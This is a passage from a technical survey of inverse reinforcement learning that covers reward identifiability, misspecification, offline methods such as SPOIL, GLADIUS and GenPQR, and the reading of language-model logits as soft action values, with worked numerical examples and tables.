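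Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove this result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* and explain it by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, which leaves $n$ degrees of freedom. They note that the economists Magnac and Thesmar had a similar result in 2002. Skalse and colleagues show that the same freedom remains if the agent applies logit choice to the ordinary $Q^*$.

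This explains the rewards that the earlier methods returned. For the two-state agent, IQ-Learn's rewards are the true ones plus shaping with a potential of 0.52 in A and 1.08 in B. Kalweit and colleagues' rewards are the true ones plus shaping with potentials of 0.25 and 0.75. The two methods set the free numbers differently, and neither uses evidence about the agent to do so.

### Swapping the two actions in A

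The free numbers cause no problems as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose again that it changes and the effects of the two actions in A are swapped, so that "stay" leads to B and "move" leaves the agent in A.

Under the true reward the agent still goes to B, but under the reward implied by the margin scores it stays in A forever. This error can still happen when the exact gaps between the action values are known. Shaping the true reward with a potential of 0 in A and 2 in B leaves the gap between the two actions in the original world at 0.5 in A and 1.5 in B, so a logit agent acts with the same frequencies as before. The table shows all three rewards and what an agent starting in A can earn after the swap.

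| Reward | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Going to B and staying | Remaining in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Implied by the margin scores | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The shaped reward fails because it gives 1 for choosing "move" in A, although that action was useful only for reaching B. If it rewarded arriving in B instead, the shaping would still cancel after the swap. But "move" always led to B in the original world, so the observer could not tell these two rewards apart.

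Random outcomes create a further ambiguity if rewards can depend on the next state, because behaviour reflects only an action's average reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right ends up to the right, above right or below right with equal probability. One reward might assign 1 to each outcome, and another might assign −1 to a step straight to the right and 2 to each diagonal step. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour on slippery ground. On firm ground, where the agent always moves straight, the first reward encourages going right and the second discourages it.

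### Observing the agent in a second situation

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, from the logit choice frequencies of two agents that share the reward but have sufficiently different discount factors or transition probabilities. They differ sufficiently when no change in the state values, apart from adding a constant, could alter the reward in the same way for both agents. In the two-state world, watching the agent before and after the swap is enough.

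Observing the agent under two discount factors can also distinguish the true reward from the shaped one. For an agent that applies logit choice to the ordinary $Q^*$, the value of moving from A exceeds the value of staying by $\gamma$ under the true reward and by $1-\gamma$ under the shaped one. These differences are equal at $\gamma=0.5$, but at $\gamma=0.8$ the agent would move from A 69% of the time under the true reward and 55% under the shaped one.

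This works in practice only if the two situations are clearly different. If the second discount factor were 0.51, the predicted frequencies would be about 62.5% and 62.0%, and an observer would need tens of thousands of visits to A to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues make the same point in general terms, since their method solves a system of linear equations that can magnify small errors in the estimated frequencies. The observer also needs to know both discount factors, which is easier when the observed agent is simulated than when it is a person.

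Another way to fix the free numbers is to know the reward of one action in every state, an idea that Geng and colleagues used in 2020. If action $a_0$ has the known reward $r_0(s)$, the formula for $R_v$ becomes

$$v(s)=r_0(s)-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_0)\,v(s').$$

This system has one equation per state and exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. In the two-state world, knowing that moving always earns 0 is enough to recover the reward of 1 for staying in B. Doing nothing is a natural choice for the action whose reward is assumed known, but if that assumption is wrong, the error carries over into the estimates for all the other actions.

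Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also help, though the data can contradict this assumption. In the two-state world, the agent can choose to end up in A or B from either state, so a logit agent with a state-only reward would choose B equally often from both. The agent in the earlier examples goes to B 59% of the time from A and 79% from B, so no state-only reward explains its behaviour.

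Even when a state-only reward fits, it may not be unique. For example, if the states alternate between day and night, adding 1 to the reward of every day state and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from the reward of every night state leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Cao and colleagues show that in deterministic environments, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked directly if a single state can lead to either of them, and indirectly if a chain of direct links connects them.

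A deadline can make a second environment unnecessary. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) analysed logit agents in deterministic environments with a fixed number of steps and a reward that does not change over time. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random outcomes. On the last step, the agent's action frequencies depend only on immediate rewards, because there are no later ones. In the two-state world, the agent would then move from A half the time under the true reward and 73% of the time under the shaped one. The frequencies on the step before reveal how much more being in B is worth than being in A, so two decisions are enough to identify the reward of an agent that starts in A, up to a constant. However, the observer has to see many such episodes, because the frequencies change with every step towards the deadline.

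An observer with only one environment and no deadline can still choose among the candidates by assuming something about the reward's structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same family of rewards, but lets policies and rewards change over time, and assumes that the true reward is sparse or has low rank (a few basic patterns account for the whole table). In the two-state world, the sparsity assumption identifies the true reward, which is the only one in the family with a single non-zero entry. If an agent has many small aims, the sparsest reward could be the wrong one.

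### Which uses need the exact reward

Identifying the reward exactly is often unnecessary. If all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in a given use, the ambiguity does not matter for that use. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity that each kind of data leaves with the ambiguity that each use can tolerate. The table combines their results with those of Skalse and Abate, for an observer with unlimited data and the correct choice model.

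| Data | Best policy in the same environment | Ranking of all policies in the same environment | Best policy under new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action values | Yes | Yes | Only if the reward does not depend on the next state |
| Logit choice frequencies | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Every optimal action in every state | Yes | Almost never | No guarantee |

The ranking of policies matters because reinforcement learning often fails to find the best one. A reward that matches the true reward only on the best policy may rank a poor policy second, and learning may then end with that policy.

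Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the dynamics or the discount factor, some of the rewards that fit the original behaviour are at distance 1 from each other, on a scale from 0 to 1 where rewards at distance 0 rank all policies identically. For the discount factor, this happens because shaping terms cancel only if the factor stays the same. If it changes from 0.5 to 0.51, every step leaves a remainder of 0.01 times the potential of the next state, and the potential can be arbitrarily large.

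This describes the worst candidate reward, not a typical one. For example, Kalweit and colleagues' reward for the two-state world still sends the agent to B after the swap. But the observer cannot know in advance whether a particular reward will transfer.

Other kinds of data can determine the reward more fully. Skalse and colleagues show that if a person compares short pieces of behaviour and makes errors that follow the logit formula, the comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Error-free comparisons would reveal less, because the rate of errors shows how close two options are. The result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors.

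### When the choice model is wrong

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns values into choices. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out whether an observer who assumes the wrong choice model can still infer a reward that has the right optimal policies, or one that ranks all policies correctly.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
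|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Logit choice on ordinary $Q^*$ | Any, if the best actions are always the most frequent ones | A wrong value of $\sigma$ only |
| Logit choice on soft values | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong value of $\sigma$ only |

Logit choice on the ordinary $Q^*$ is therefore a fairly safe assumption for an observer who only wants to know what is best. It does not fit every plausible agent, such as the earlier traveller who favoured the side with more routes even though no route was better.

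None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that small mistakes of this kind would cause only small errors in the reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded instead that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They find the importance of the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily and cannot easily work out afterwards which one an agent used.

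Small errors in the observed frequencies can cause a similar problem. An agent that takes one action 51% of the time has a gap of 0.04 in its favour, while one that takes it 49% of the time has the same gap against it, so almost identical policies can reflect opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which choices vary smoothly with the reward has this problem. They note that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which few real agents are likely to have.

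Assumptions about the reward can make some of these inferences valid. For example, if the observer knows that only one transition has a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer matters, because the discount factor does not affect which policy is best. The negative theorems allow for every possible reward, so they rule out a general guarantee for the standard models but do not show that inference usually fails.

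The standard models are probably wrong about people. They assume a constant discount factor, but behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically and are much more impatient about short delays than long ones, so someone who plans to save next month's pay and then spends it may not have changed their aims. People are also often averse to risk, which none of the three models includes. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that a wrong choice model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

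### Separating goals from errors

An observer could try to learn both the choice model and the reward from behaviour, instead of assuming the choice model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to do this, even with a preference for simple explanations. They are concerned with AI systems that would learn human values by watching people, whose mistakes are systematic and not just random.

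They describe a person as a reward and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the policy. Any reward is consistent with it, because there is a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward is.

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and give three explanations that are nearly as short as any can be:

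- The person has a reward of zero everywhere, and the planner always produces the observed policy.
- The person has a reward of 1 for each action they actually take and 0 for all others, and the planner picks whatever has the highest immediate reward.
- The person has the negative of that reward, and the planner picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair that explains the policy can be used to compute it by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three explanations adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so each is close to the minimum complexity. The second explanation uses the familiar reward for copying the expert.

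Even if the sensible explanation were equally simple, reversing both the reward and the planner would give the same behaviour and add almost nothing to the program's length. An agent that moves to B and stays there may want to be in B and plan well, or may want to avoid B and always choose the worst plan. An AI system that adopted the second explanation would work against the person it observed. Observing more environments helps in Cao and colleagues' theorem, but not here, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment.

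Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the three above. An accurate account of a person's biases would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. The results about simplicity depend on using a "reasonable" programming language. In a language designed to favour it, the sensible explanation could be the shortest.

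The impossibility result is convincing for an observer who assumes only simplicity, but most methods assume more. Logit choice assumes that people take better actions more often, which rules out the reversed explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions" and accept that a few might be enough. People routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions.

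One response is to build known biases into the planner. Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, but this method works only for biases that researchers have already identified. Another response is to treat apparent errors as the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is extremely difficult in practice and would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. A third is to learn the planner from data while keeping it close to logit choice. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but met significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate.

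Skalse and Abate conclude that researchers should be cautious about using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want. They recommend testing learned rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other evidence such as direct comparisons, and planning in ways that allow for errors in the reward. Their warning applies less to imitation, where a reward only has to produce the right behaviour, not match the person's intentions.

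## Estimating action values from fixed records, with guarantees (2025–2026)

An expert's log contains no evidence about where an untaken action leads, so any value below that of the expert's own choice fits the log. Under logit choice, however, the exact value matters, because every action contributes to the soft value of its state. For the logit agent in the earlier examples, staying in B is worth 2.23 and leaving is worth 0.88. If an observer estimates both at 2.23, the soft value of B rises from 2.46 to 2.92. Staying in B and moving from A both lead to B, so under the inverse Bellman equation the inferred reward for staying falls from 1 to 0.77 and the reward for moving falls from 0 to −0.23. A method that fits its values through the Bellman equation also passes the error back to earlier states.

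More records from the same expert do not help estimate the value of an action the expert never takes. Recent methods therefore add assumptions or information, such as a restriction on the possible action-value functions, a known reward for one action, or a model of the environment.

### Matching any expert without a model

One option is to guarantee the learner's performance without estimating the expert's values. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, do this with a method called saddle-point offline imitation learning (SPOIL), which uses only recorded states and actions. It starts from a standard identity. Let $\rho$ be a policy's expected discounted reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so that rewards between 0 and 1 give a return between 0 and 1. Then

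$$\rho(\text{expert})-\rho(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\Big[Q^\pi(s,a)-\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,b)\Big].$$

The learner's shortfall is the average amount by which the expert's action beats the learner's own choice, in the states that the expert visits. The values in the formula are the learner's, and the observer cannot compute them because the reward is hidden. But if a known set of functions contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy, the shortfall is at most the largest value that the right-hand side takes over that set. SPOIL looks for a policy that makes this worst case small:

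1. Start with a policy that chooses among all actions with equal probability.
2. Find the function $Q$ in the set under which the recorded actions beat the current policy by the most.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta\,Q(s,a))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, pick one of the policies at random as the output.

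The linear version of SPOIL assumes that every policy's action values are a weighted sum of $d$ known features. It comes within about $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return using on the order of $d/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For general sets of functions, the number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

The bounds hold for any expert, including one that changes its behaviour over time or responds to things missing from the recorded state. Standard bounds for behavioural cloning require a known set of policies that includes the expert's, and they grow with the size of that set. Abbeel and Ng's projection method also works with any expert, but it requires the transition probabilities. When Moulin and colleagues compare the number of trajectories needed under the ordinary discounted return, SPOIL's linear bound is larger than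 the projection method's by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when $\gamma=0.99$.

This guarantee covers imitation, not the accuracy of $Q$. The function found in step 2 is a worst case for the current policy, not an estimate of anyone's values. In the two-state world, with a table of scores, the first such function gives equal positive scores to the expert's two actions and equal negative scores to the others. These scores mark the expert's choices but don't reflect that staying in B is worth twice as much as moving from A.

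Without its entropy bonus and reward penalty, IQ-Learn has the same objective as SPOIL. IQ-Learn searches over $Q$ and computes the best policy for each one. SPOIL instead searches over policies and computes the worst $Q$ for each, which makes a bound on the final policy possible.

Moulin and colleagues first tested SPOIL on a random problem with 500 states, 1,000 actions and seven features. One expert was a logit policy with seven parameters, and the other was a three-layer neural network trained to copy it. SPOIL did well with both. Behavioural cloning did much worse when it had to fit the neural network, although the policies it could choose from included the expert. The problem favoured SPOIL because the environment was simpler than the policy, and the researchers say that in other problems the policy is simpler.

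On three small control tasks, SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than behavioural cloning. However, the neural version takes a single gradient step instead of computing the exact worst case that the proof requires, so the theorem does not cover it. The researchers also scored the best policy that each algorithm found, which a learner with only fixed records could not identify.

### A known reward for one action

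To estimate $Q$ itself, the observer has to settle the free number in each state that logit choice leaves open. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, use an anchor action, one action in each state whose reward the observer already knows. They assume that the expert follows logit choice with soft values, and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\mathbf{1}_{a=a_0}\big(r_0(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V_{\text{soft}}(s')-Q(s,a_0)\big)^2\Big],$$

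where $\pi_Q$ is the logit policy for $Q$, $a_0$ is the anchor action and $r_0(s)$ is its known reward. The first term is the behavioural-cloning loss, which fixes the differences between actions. The second is the squared Bellman error, counted only when the expert takes the anchor action, and it fixes the level of the values in each state.

Random outcomes bias the sampled squared error upwards, as in earlier methods that minimise a Bellman residual. Kang and colleagues remove this bias by training a second function, $\zeta(s,a)$, to predict the average soft value of the next state, and subtracting $\gamma^2(V_{\text{soft}}(s')-\zeta(s,a))^2$ from the squared error. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between gradient steps on $\zeta$ and $Q$. It then computes the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$, without a transition model.

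The theory covers only states the expert can reach. Logit choice gives every action in those states a positive probability, so with enough data every action is observed. The root-mean-square error in $Q$ has two parts. One falls as $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded transitions, so halving it takes four times as much data. The other falls at best as $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of gradient steps, so halving it takes at least sixteen times as many steps.

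This guarantee covers action values, but it weights the error for each action by how often the expert takes it. If the expert takes an action once in 1,000 decisions, an error of 3 in its value produces a root-mean-square error of less than 0.1. Rare actions can therefore have badly wrong values even when the overall error is small.

The main test was a simulated version of Rust's bus-engine problem. The manager either pays a maintenance cost equal to the bus's mileage, on a scale from 1 to 20, or pays 5 to replace the engine and reset the mileage to 1. The discount factor was 0.95, and the data contained 100 decisions per bus. The table gives the average percentage error in the recovered reward.

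| Number of buses | GLADIUS | Rust's estimator | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.44% | 3.62% | 114% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% | 0.71% | 113% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 0.12% | 0.40% | 119% | 46% |

GLADIUS matched or beat Rust's estimator, which was given the true transition probabilities and the correct formula for the reward. The large errors of the other two methods are less informative. Their objectives omit the anchor action's known reward, so they could not recover the right level.

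The error measure also favours GLADIUS, because it weights each decision by how often the expert makes it. About 70% of the maintenance decisions that Kang and colleagues report for 1,000 buses occurred at mileage 1, and none at mileage 10. Rust's estimator is given the formula for the reward, which helped most where there were no records. For maintenance at mileage 10, it estimated a reward of −10.12 and GLADIUS estimated −9.36, while the true reward was −10.

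In a harder version, the researchers added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state. With 1,000 buses, the error of GLADIUS rose from 1.24% with two irrelevant variables to 11.35% with 100. The theorem does not explain this impressive result, because its proof requires a network that can adjust its output separately for every sampled state and action. Such a network needs at least one weight for each of these outputs. With 20 or more irrelevant variables, the network in the experiment, which had two hidden layers of ten units, had far fewer weights than that.

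Any $Q$ that minimises the full objective also minimises the cloning loss, but not the other way round. Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is the easier problem and predict that behavioural cloning should do better at it. Their results support this only weakly. With one demonstration of the moon-landing game, GLADIUS scored 107% of the expert's average and cloning 103%; with seven, they scored 101% and 106%. These gaps are smaller than the standard deviations, which were all at least ten points.

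### Classification followed by regression

Two standard procedures, run in sequence, can also recover the same reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) starts from $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the simplest reward that explains a logit agent's behaviour, and looks for the potential shaping that turns it into the true reward.

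To do this, the observer needs a distribution $\mu$ over actions whose average reward $g(s)$ is known in each state. An anchor action is the special case in which $\mu$ always picks that action. The method, GenPQR, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the expert's choices to estimate $\log\pi(a\mid s)$.
2. Use regression to find the action values of an agent that follows $\mu$ and receives the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)$.
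3. Subtract the $\mu$-average of these values in each state and add $g(s)$. The result is the reward.

Step 2 is ordinary policy evaluation, so it requires neither maximizing over actions nor searching for a reward. A standard method is fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly regresses the reward plus the discounted next value on the current state and action.

Suppose the observer of the two-state logit agent knows that moving always earns 0. The logarithms of the agent's action frequencies are −0.88 for staying in A, −0.53 for moving from A, −0.23 for staying in B and −1.58 for moving from B. An agent that received these numbers as rewards and always moved would collect −1.76 from A and −2.46 from B. If it stayed in B once before moving, it would collect −0.23 plus half of −2.46, or −1.46. This is 1 more than the −2.46 it would collect by moving at once, so the recovered reward for staying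 in B is 1, which matches the true reward.

The accuracy of the answer depends on the extra knowledge. If the observer instead assumed that the average reward in each state was zero, the method would return 0.125 for moving from A and 0.625 for staying in B, the same rewards that Kalweit and colleagues' method gave. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that $g$ could come from a second data set. In medicine, for example, the observer could get the average reward in each state directly from records of patients' outcomes under the same treatment policy.

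GenPQR does not need transition probabilities, but the expert must take every action with positive probability, and the records must cover the states that follow. The method is again weakest for rare actions. If an action's true probability is 1% and the classifier estimates 0.1%, the natural logarithm of the estimate is off by 2.3. If $\mu$ uses that action, step 2 carries the error back to earlier states.

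The guarantees bound the recovered reward's error by the classifier's error plus the regression's error, for any suitable classifier and regression method. In experiments, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier anchor-action method by Geng and colleagues, and remained accurate as the number of actions grew. DeepPQR became unreliable when the anchor action was rare because it learns from records of that action alone, whereas GenPQR can share information between actions.

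The results of Skalse and colleagues imply that policies can be ranked in the original environment without knowing the exact reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, used as the reward, gives exactly the same difference in value between any two policies as the recovered reward.

### A faster rate when the dynamics are known

How many demonstrations does an observer need if the environment is fully known? Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for maximum-entropy methods. The task has a fixed number of steps, and the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with weights $\theta$. The observer minimises

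$$J^*(\theta)-\theta\cdot\hat\phi_E,$$

where $J^*(\theta)$ is the highest possible expected reward plus entropy bonus under $\theta$, and $\hat\phi_E$ is the average total of each feature over the expert's trajectories. Computing $J^*$ means solving the decision problem, so the method needs the transition probabilities or a simulator.

Earlier bounds on how far this objective is from its minimum fell as $n^{-1/2}$ with the number of trajectories $n$, and grew with the square of the task's length. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of $n^{-1}$, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of 100 times as many. The same rate applies to the amount by which the divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions exceeds what the best reward in the chosen class would leave.

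The demonstrations enter the objective only through $\hat\phi_E$, which multiplies $\theta$, so they change the objective's slope but not its curvature. Near its minimum, the objective is approximately quadratic. A sampling error of order $n^{-1/2}$ in the average features moves the minimizer by a similar amount, and the objective rises with the square of that distance, which is of order $n^{-1}$. The main technical step is to prove that the curvature does not change too quickly.

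The error in the reward weights falls as $n^{-1/2}$, like the error in $Q$ for GLADIUS. When the dynamics are deterministic and the reward class contains the expert's reward, no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

Earlier results on recovering the weights required the expert to visit all states often enough. The new theorem drops this condition but requires every change in the weights to affect behaviour. Its bound scales the error in each direction by how strongly a change in that direction affects behaviour. The estimate of a weight that matters only for actions the expert rarely takes can therefore be very inaccurate and still satisfy the bound.

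Knowing the dynamics does not always reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Foster, Block and Misra's 2024 bound for behavioural cloning is also of order $d/n$ when the policy is a logit function of $d$ features. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, inverse reinforcement learning is preferable when the expert has a simple reward but a complicated policy, and cloning when the policy is simple but the reward is complicated. They report no experiments and leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach the best possible rate when outcomes are random.

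### Penalising untried actions

Forward Q-learning from fixed records also suffers from inflated values for untried actions. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the forward loss that lowers the values of all actions and raises those of the recorded ones. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, uses the same idea when the reward is unknown. The algorithm alternates between two updates:

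- With the reward fixed, it fits $Q$ to the soft Bellman equation, plus $\alpha$ times the penalty $\log\sum_b\exp Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)$, where $a$ is the recorded action.
- With $Q$ fixed, it trains a reward network to predict the implied reward, $Q(s,a)-\gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')$, on the expert's transitions.

The penalty equals $-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$, so on expert data it is the behavioural-cloning loss. If outcomes are deterministic and the reward network fits the implied reward perfectly, the Bellman error on those transitions is zero, and only the cloning loss still changes $Q$. The method has no anchor action or other condition to determine the level of the values in each state. It avoids assigning high values to untried actions, but doesn't identify their true values.

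Park proves that the alternation converges if a full round of updates always brings two different rewards closer together. The paper assumes this property rather than deriving it from the data or the environment. The proof also treats the reward update as maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions for a fixed $Q$. As Park notes, that likelihood does not depend on the reward, so the algorithm uses regression instead. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that the algorithm that produced the results converges.

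The experiments used four simulated robots. With one expert trajectory, BiCQL-ML did better than behavioural cloning, ValueDICE and an adversarial method on three, and ValueDICE was slightly ahead on Half-Cheetah. With ten trajectories, BiCQL-ML matched or beat the others on all four. But Park trained a forward algorithm in the simulator to turn the learned reward into a policy, so only the reward learning was offline. The comparison measures returns, not how close the learned reward is to the true one.

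### When Q is a quadratic form

In linear-quadratic control, a few numbers determine the value of every action, including those the expert never takes. The state $x$ and the control $u$ are vectors. The state changes linearly in both, apart from random disturbances, and the agent incurs a cost $x^\top N x+u^\top R u$ at each moment. The best control is a fixed linear function of the state, $u=Kx$. $Q$ is a quadratic form in $x$ and $u$, so with $n$ state variables and $m$ controls it has $(n+m)(n+m+1)/2$ unknown coefficients.

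An expert that always follows its rule does not supply enough data to determine $Q$. With one state variable and one control, $Q=ax^2+2bxu+cu^2$. If $u$ always equals $Kx$, every record has $Q=(a+2bK+cK^2)\,x^2$, which determines only one combination of the three coefficients. To recover all three, the observer needs records in which the control varies independently of the state.

*Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds probing noise to the expert's control. The systems it studies run in continuous time and have both steady random noise and sudden jumps, such as a credit default. The algorithm is given the expert's rule $K$ but not the dynamics or how often jumps occur. The user picks a control cost $R$, and the algorithm looks for a state cost $N$ that makes the expert's rule optimal. It estimates the coefficients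 of $Q$ from the noisy trajectories, updates $N$ by matrix algebra, and repeats both steps on the same data.

This process is meant to solve two matrix equations that share an unknown matrix $P$. In the first, $P$ gives the cost of the best rule under $N$ and $R$, and in the second, it gives the cost of following the expert's rule. Subtracting them gives $(K_E-K)^\top M(K_E-K)=0$, where $K_E$ is the expert's rule, $K$ is the best rule and $M$ is positive definite, so the two rules must be equal. This is the linear-quadratic counterpart of Ng and Russell's condition that the expert's policy be optimal.

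Du and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, which is much harder to prove for neural networks. But it converges to an equivalent cost, which may not be the expert's own. For example, doubling both $N$ and $R$ leaves the best rule unchanged, so the user's choice of $R$ sets the scale. The exact quadratic form solves the problem of untaken actions, but many rewards can still explain the same behaviour.

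### Imitation guarantees and value guarantees

The table compares what each method assumes with what its theory covers.

| Method | Dynamics | What stands in for data on untaken actions | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOIL (Moulin and colleagues) | Unknown | A known set of functions contains every policy's $Q$ | The learner's return |
| GLADIUS (Kang and colleagues) | Unknown | The expert sometimes takes every action, and one reward per state is known | $Q$ on the expert's states and actions |
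| GenPQR (van der Laan and colleagues) | Unknown | The expert sometimes takes every action, and an average reward per state is known | The reward |
| Maximum entropy (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | Known | A model, and a reward linear in known features | The learner's trajectories and the reward weights |
| BiCQL-ML (Park) | Unknown | A penalty that lowers their values | Convergence, under a strong assumption |
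| Inverse Q-learning for linear systems (Du and colleagues) | Unknown but linear | Probing noise and a quadratic $Q$ | Convergence to a cost that explains the expert's rule |

If the expert always chooses the same action in a given state, SPOIL's bound still holds, because it makes no assumption about how the expert chooses. The guarantees for GLADIUS and GenPQR fail, because the actions the expert never chooses have probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Knowing the reward for another action does not fix this.

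The published results do not show which method is best at imitation. SPOIL and GLADIUS were tested on the same three control tasks, but the experts were trained with different algorithms, and the SPOIL tests kept only every 5th or 20th step of each demonstration.

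## Language models read as action-value functions (2024–2026)

To compute a reward from action values, an observer has to know or estimate where each action leads. This is trivial for a language model, because it writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice adds that token to the text. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups used this fact to treat a language model's outputs as action values and derive a reward from them.

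### Text generation as a decision process

In the token-level MDP, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token appended. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that the transitions are deterministic and known, but the reward is missing. No state can recur and responses have a limited length, so researchers often leave out the discount factor.

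The network outputs a number called a logit, $f(s,a)$, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is proportional to $\exp f(s,a)$, which is logit choice with $f$ in place of $Q$. Training raises the probability of the token the human writer used next. Next-token training is therefore behavioural cloning under logit choice, with the writers as the experts.

If the logits are soft action values, the soft inverse Bellman equation gives the implied reward

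$$r(s,a)=f(s,a)-V(s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s'),$$

where $V$ is the soft value, set to zero once the response has ended. As always under logit choice, the probabilities leave one free number per state, here a constant added to all its logits.

Suppose a model asked "Is Paris in France?" assigns a logit of 3 to "Yes" and 0 to "No", then always adds a full stop and ends. The full stop's logit can be any number, as long as the other logits stay far below it. The table uses a full-stop logit of 5 after "Yes" and two alternative values after "No".

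| First word | Logit of the full stop | Reward for the word | Reward for the full stop | Total | Total with the full stop weighted 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | −2 | 5 | 3 | 2.75 |
| No | 9 | −9 | 9 | 0 | −0.45 |
| No | −5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both versions of "No" produce the same text with the same probability, but "Yes" looks like the better opening word in the first version and "No" looks better in the second. The unweighted totals do not change, because the state values cancel along the response and leave only the value of the prompt. Logits can therefore rank complete responses to the same prompt, but only in order of probability. Judging part of a response, or comparing responses to different prompts, requires a way to set the free numbers.

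### Fitting a soft Q function to preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. The original derivation treated a whole response as a single action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the same method by treating each token as an action.

They assume that the agent maximises reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before preference training. A number $\beta$ sets the strength of this second aim. The soft Bellman equation is then $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)+V(s')$. Solving it for the reward and adding up the tokens of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives

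$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=V(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model of preferences sets the log-odds of preferring one response equal to the difference in their total rewards. Both responses start from the same prompt, so $V(x)$ cancels. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, this leaves the DPO loss, where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability:

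$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

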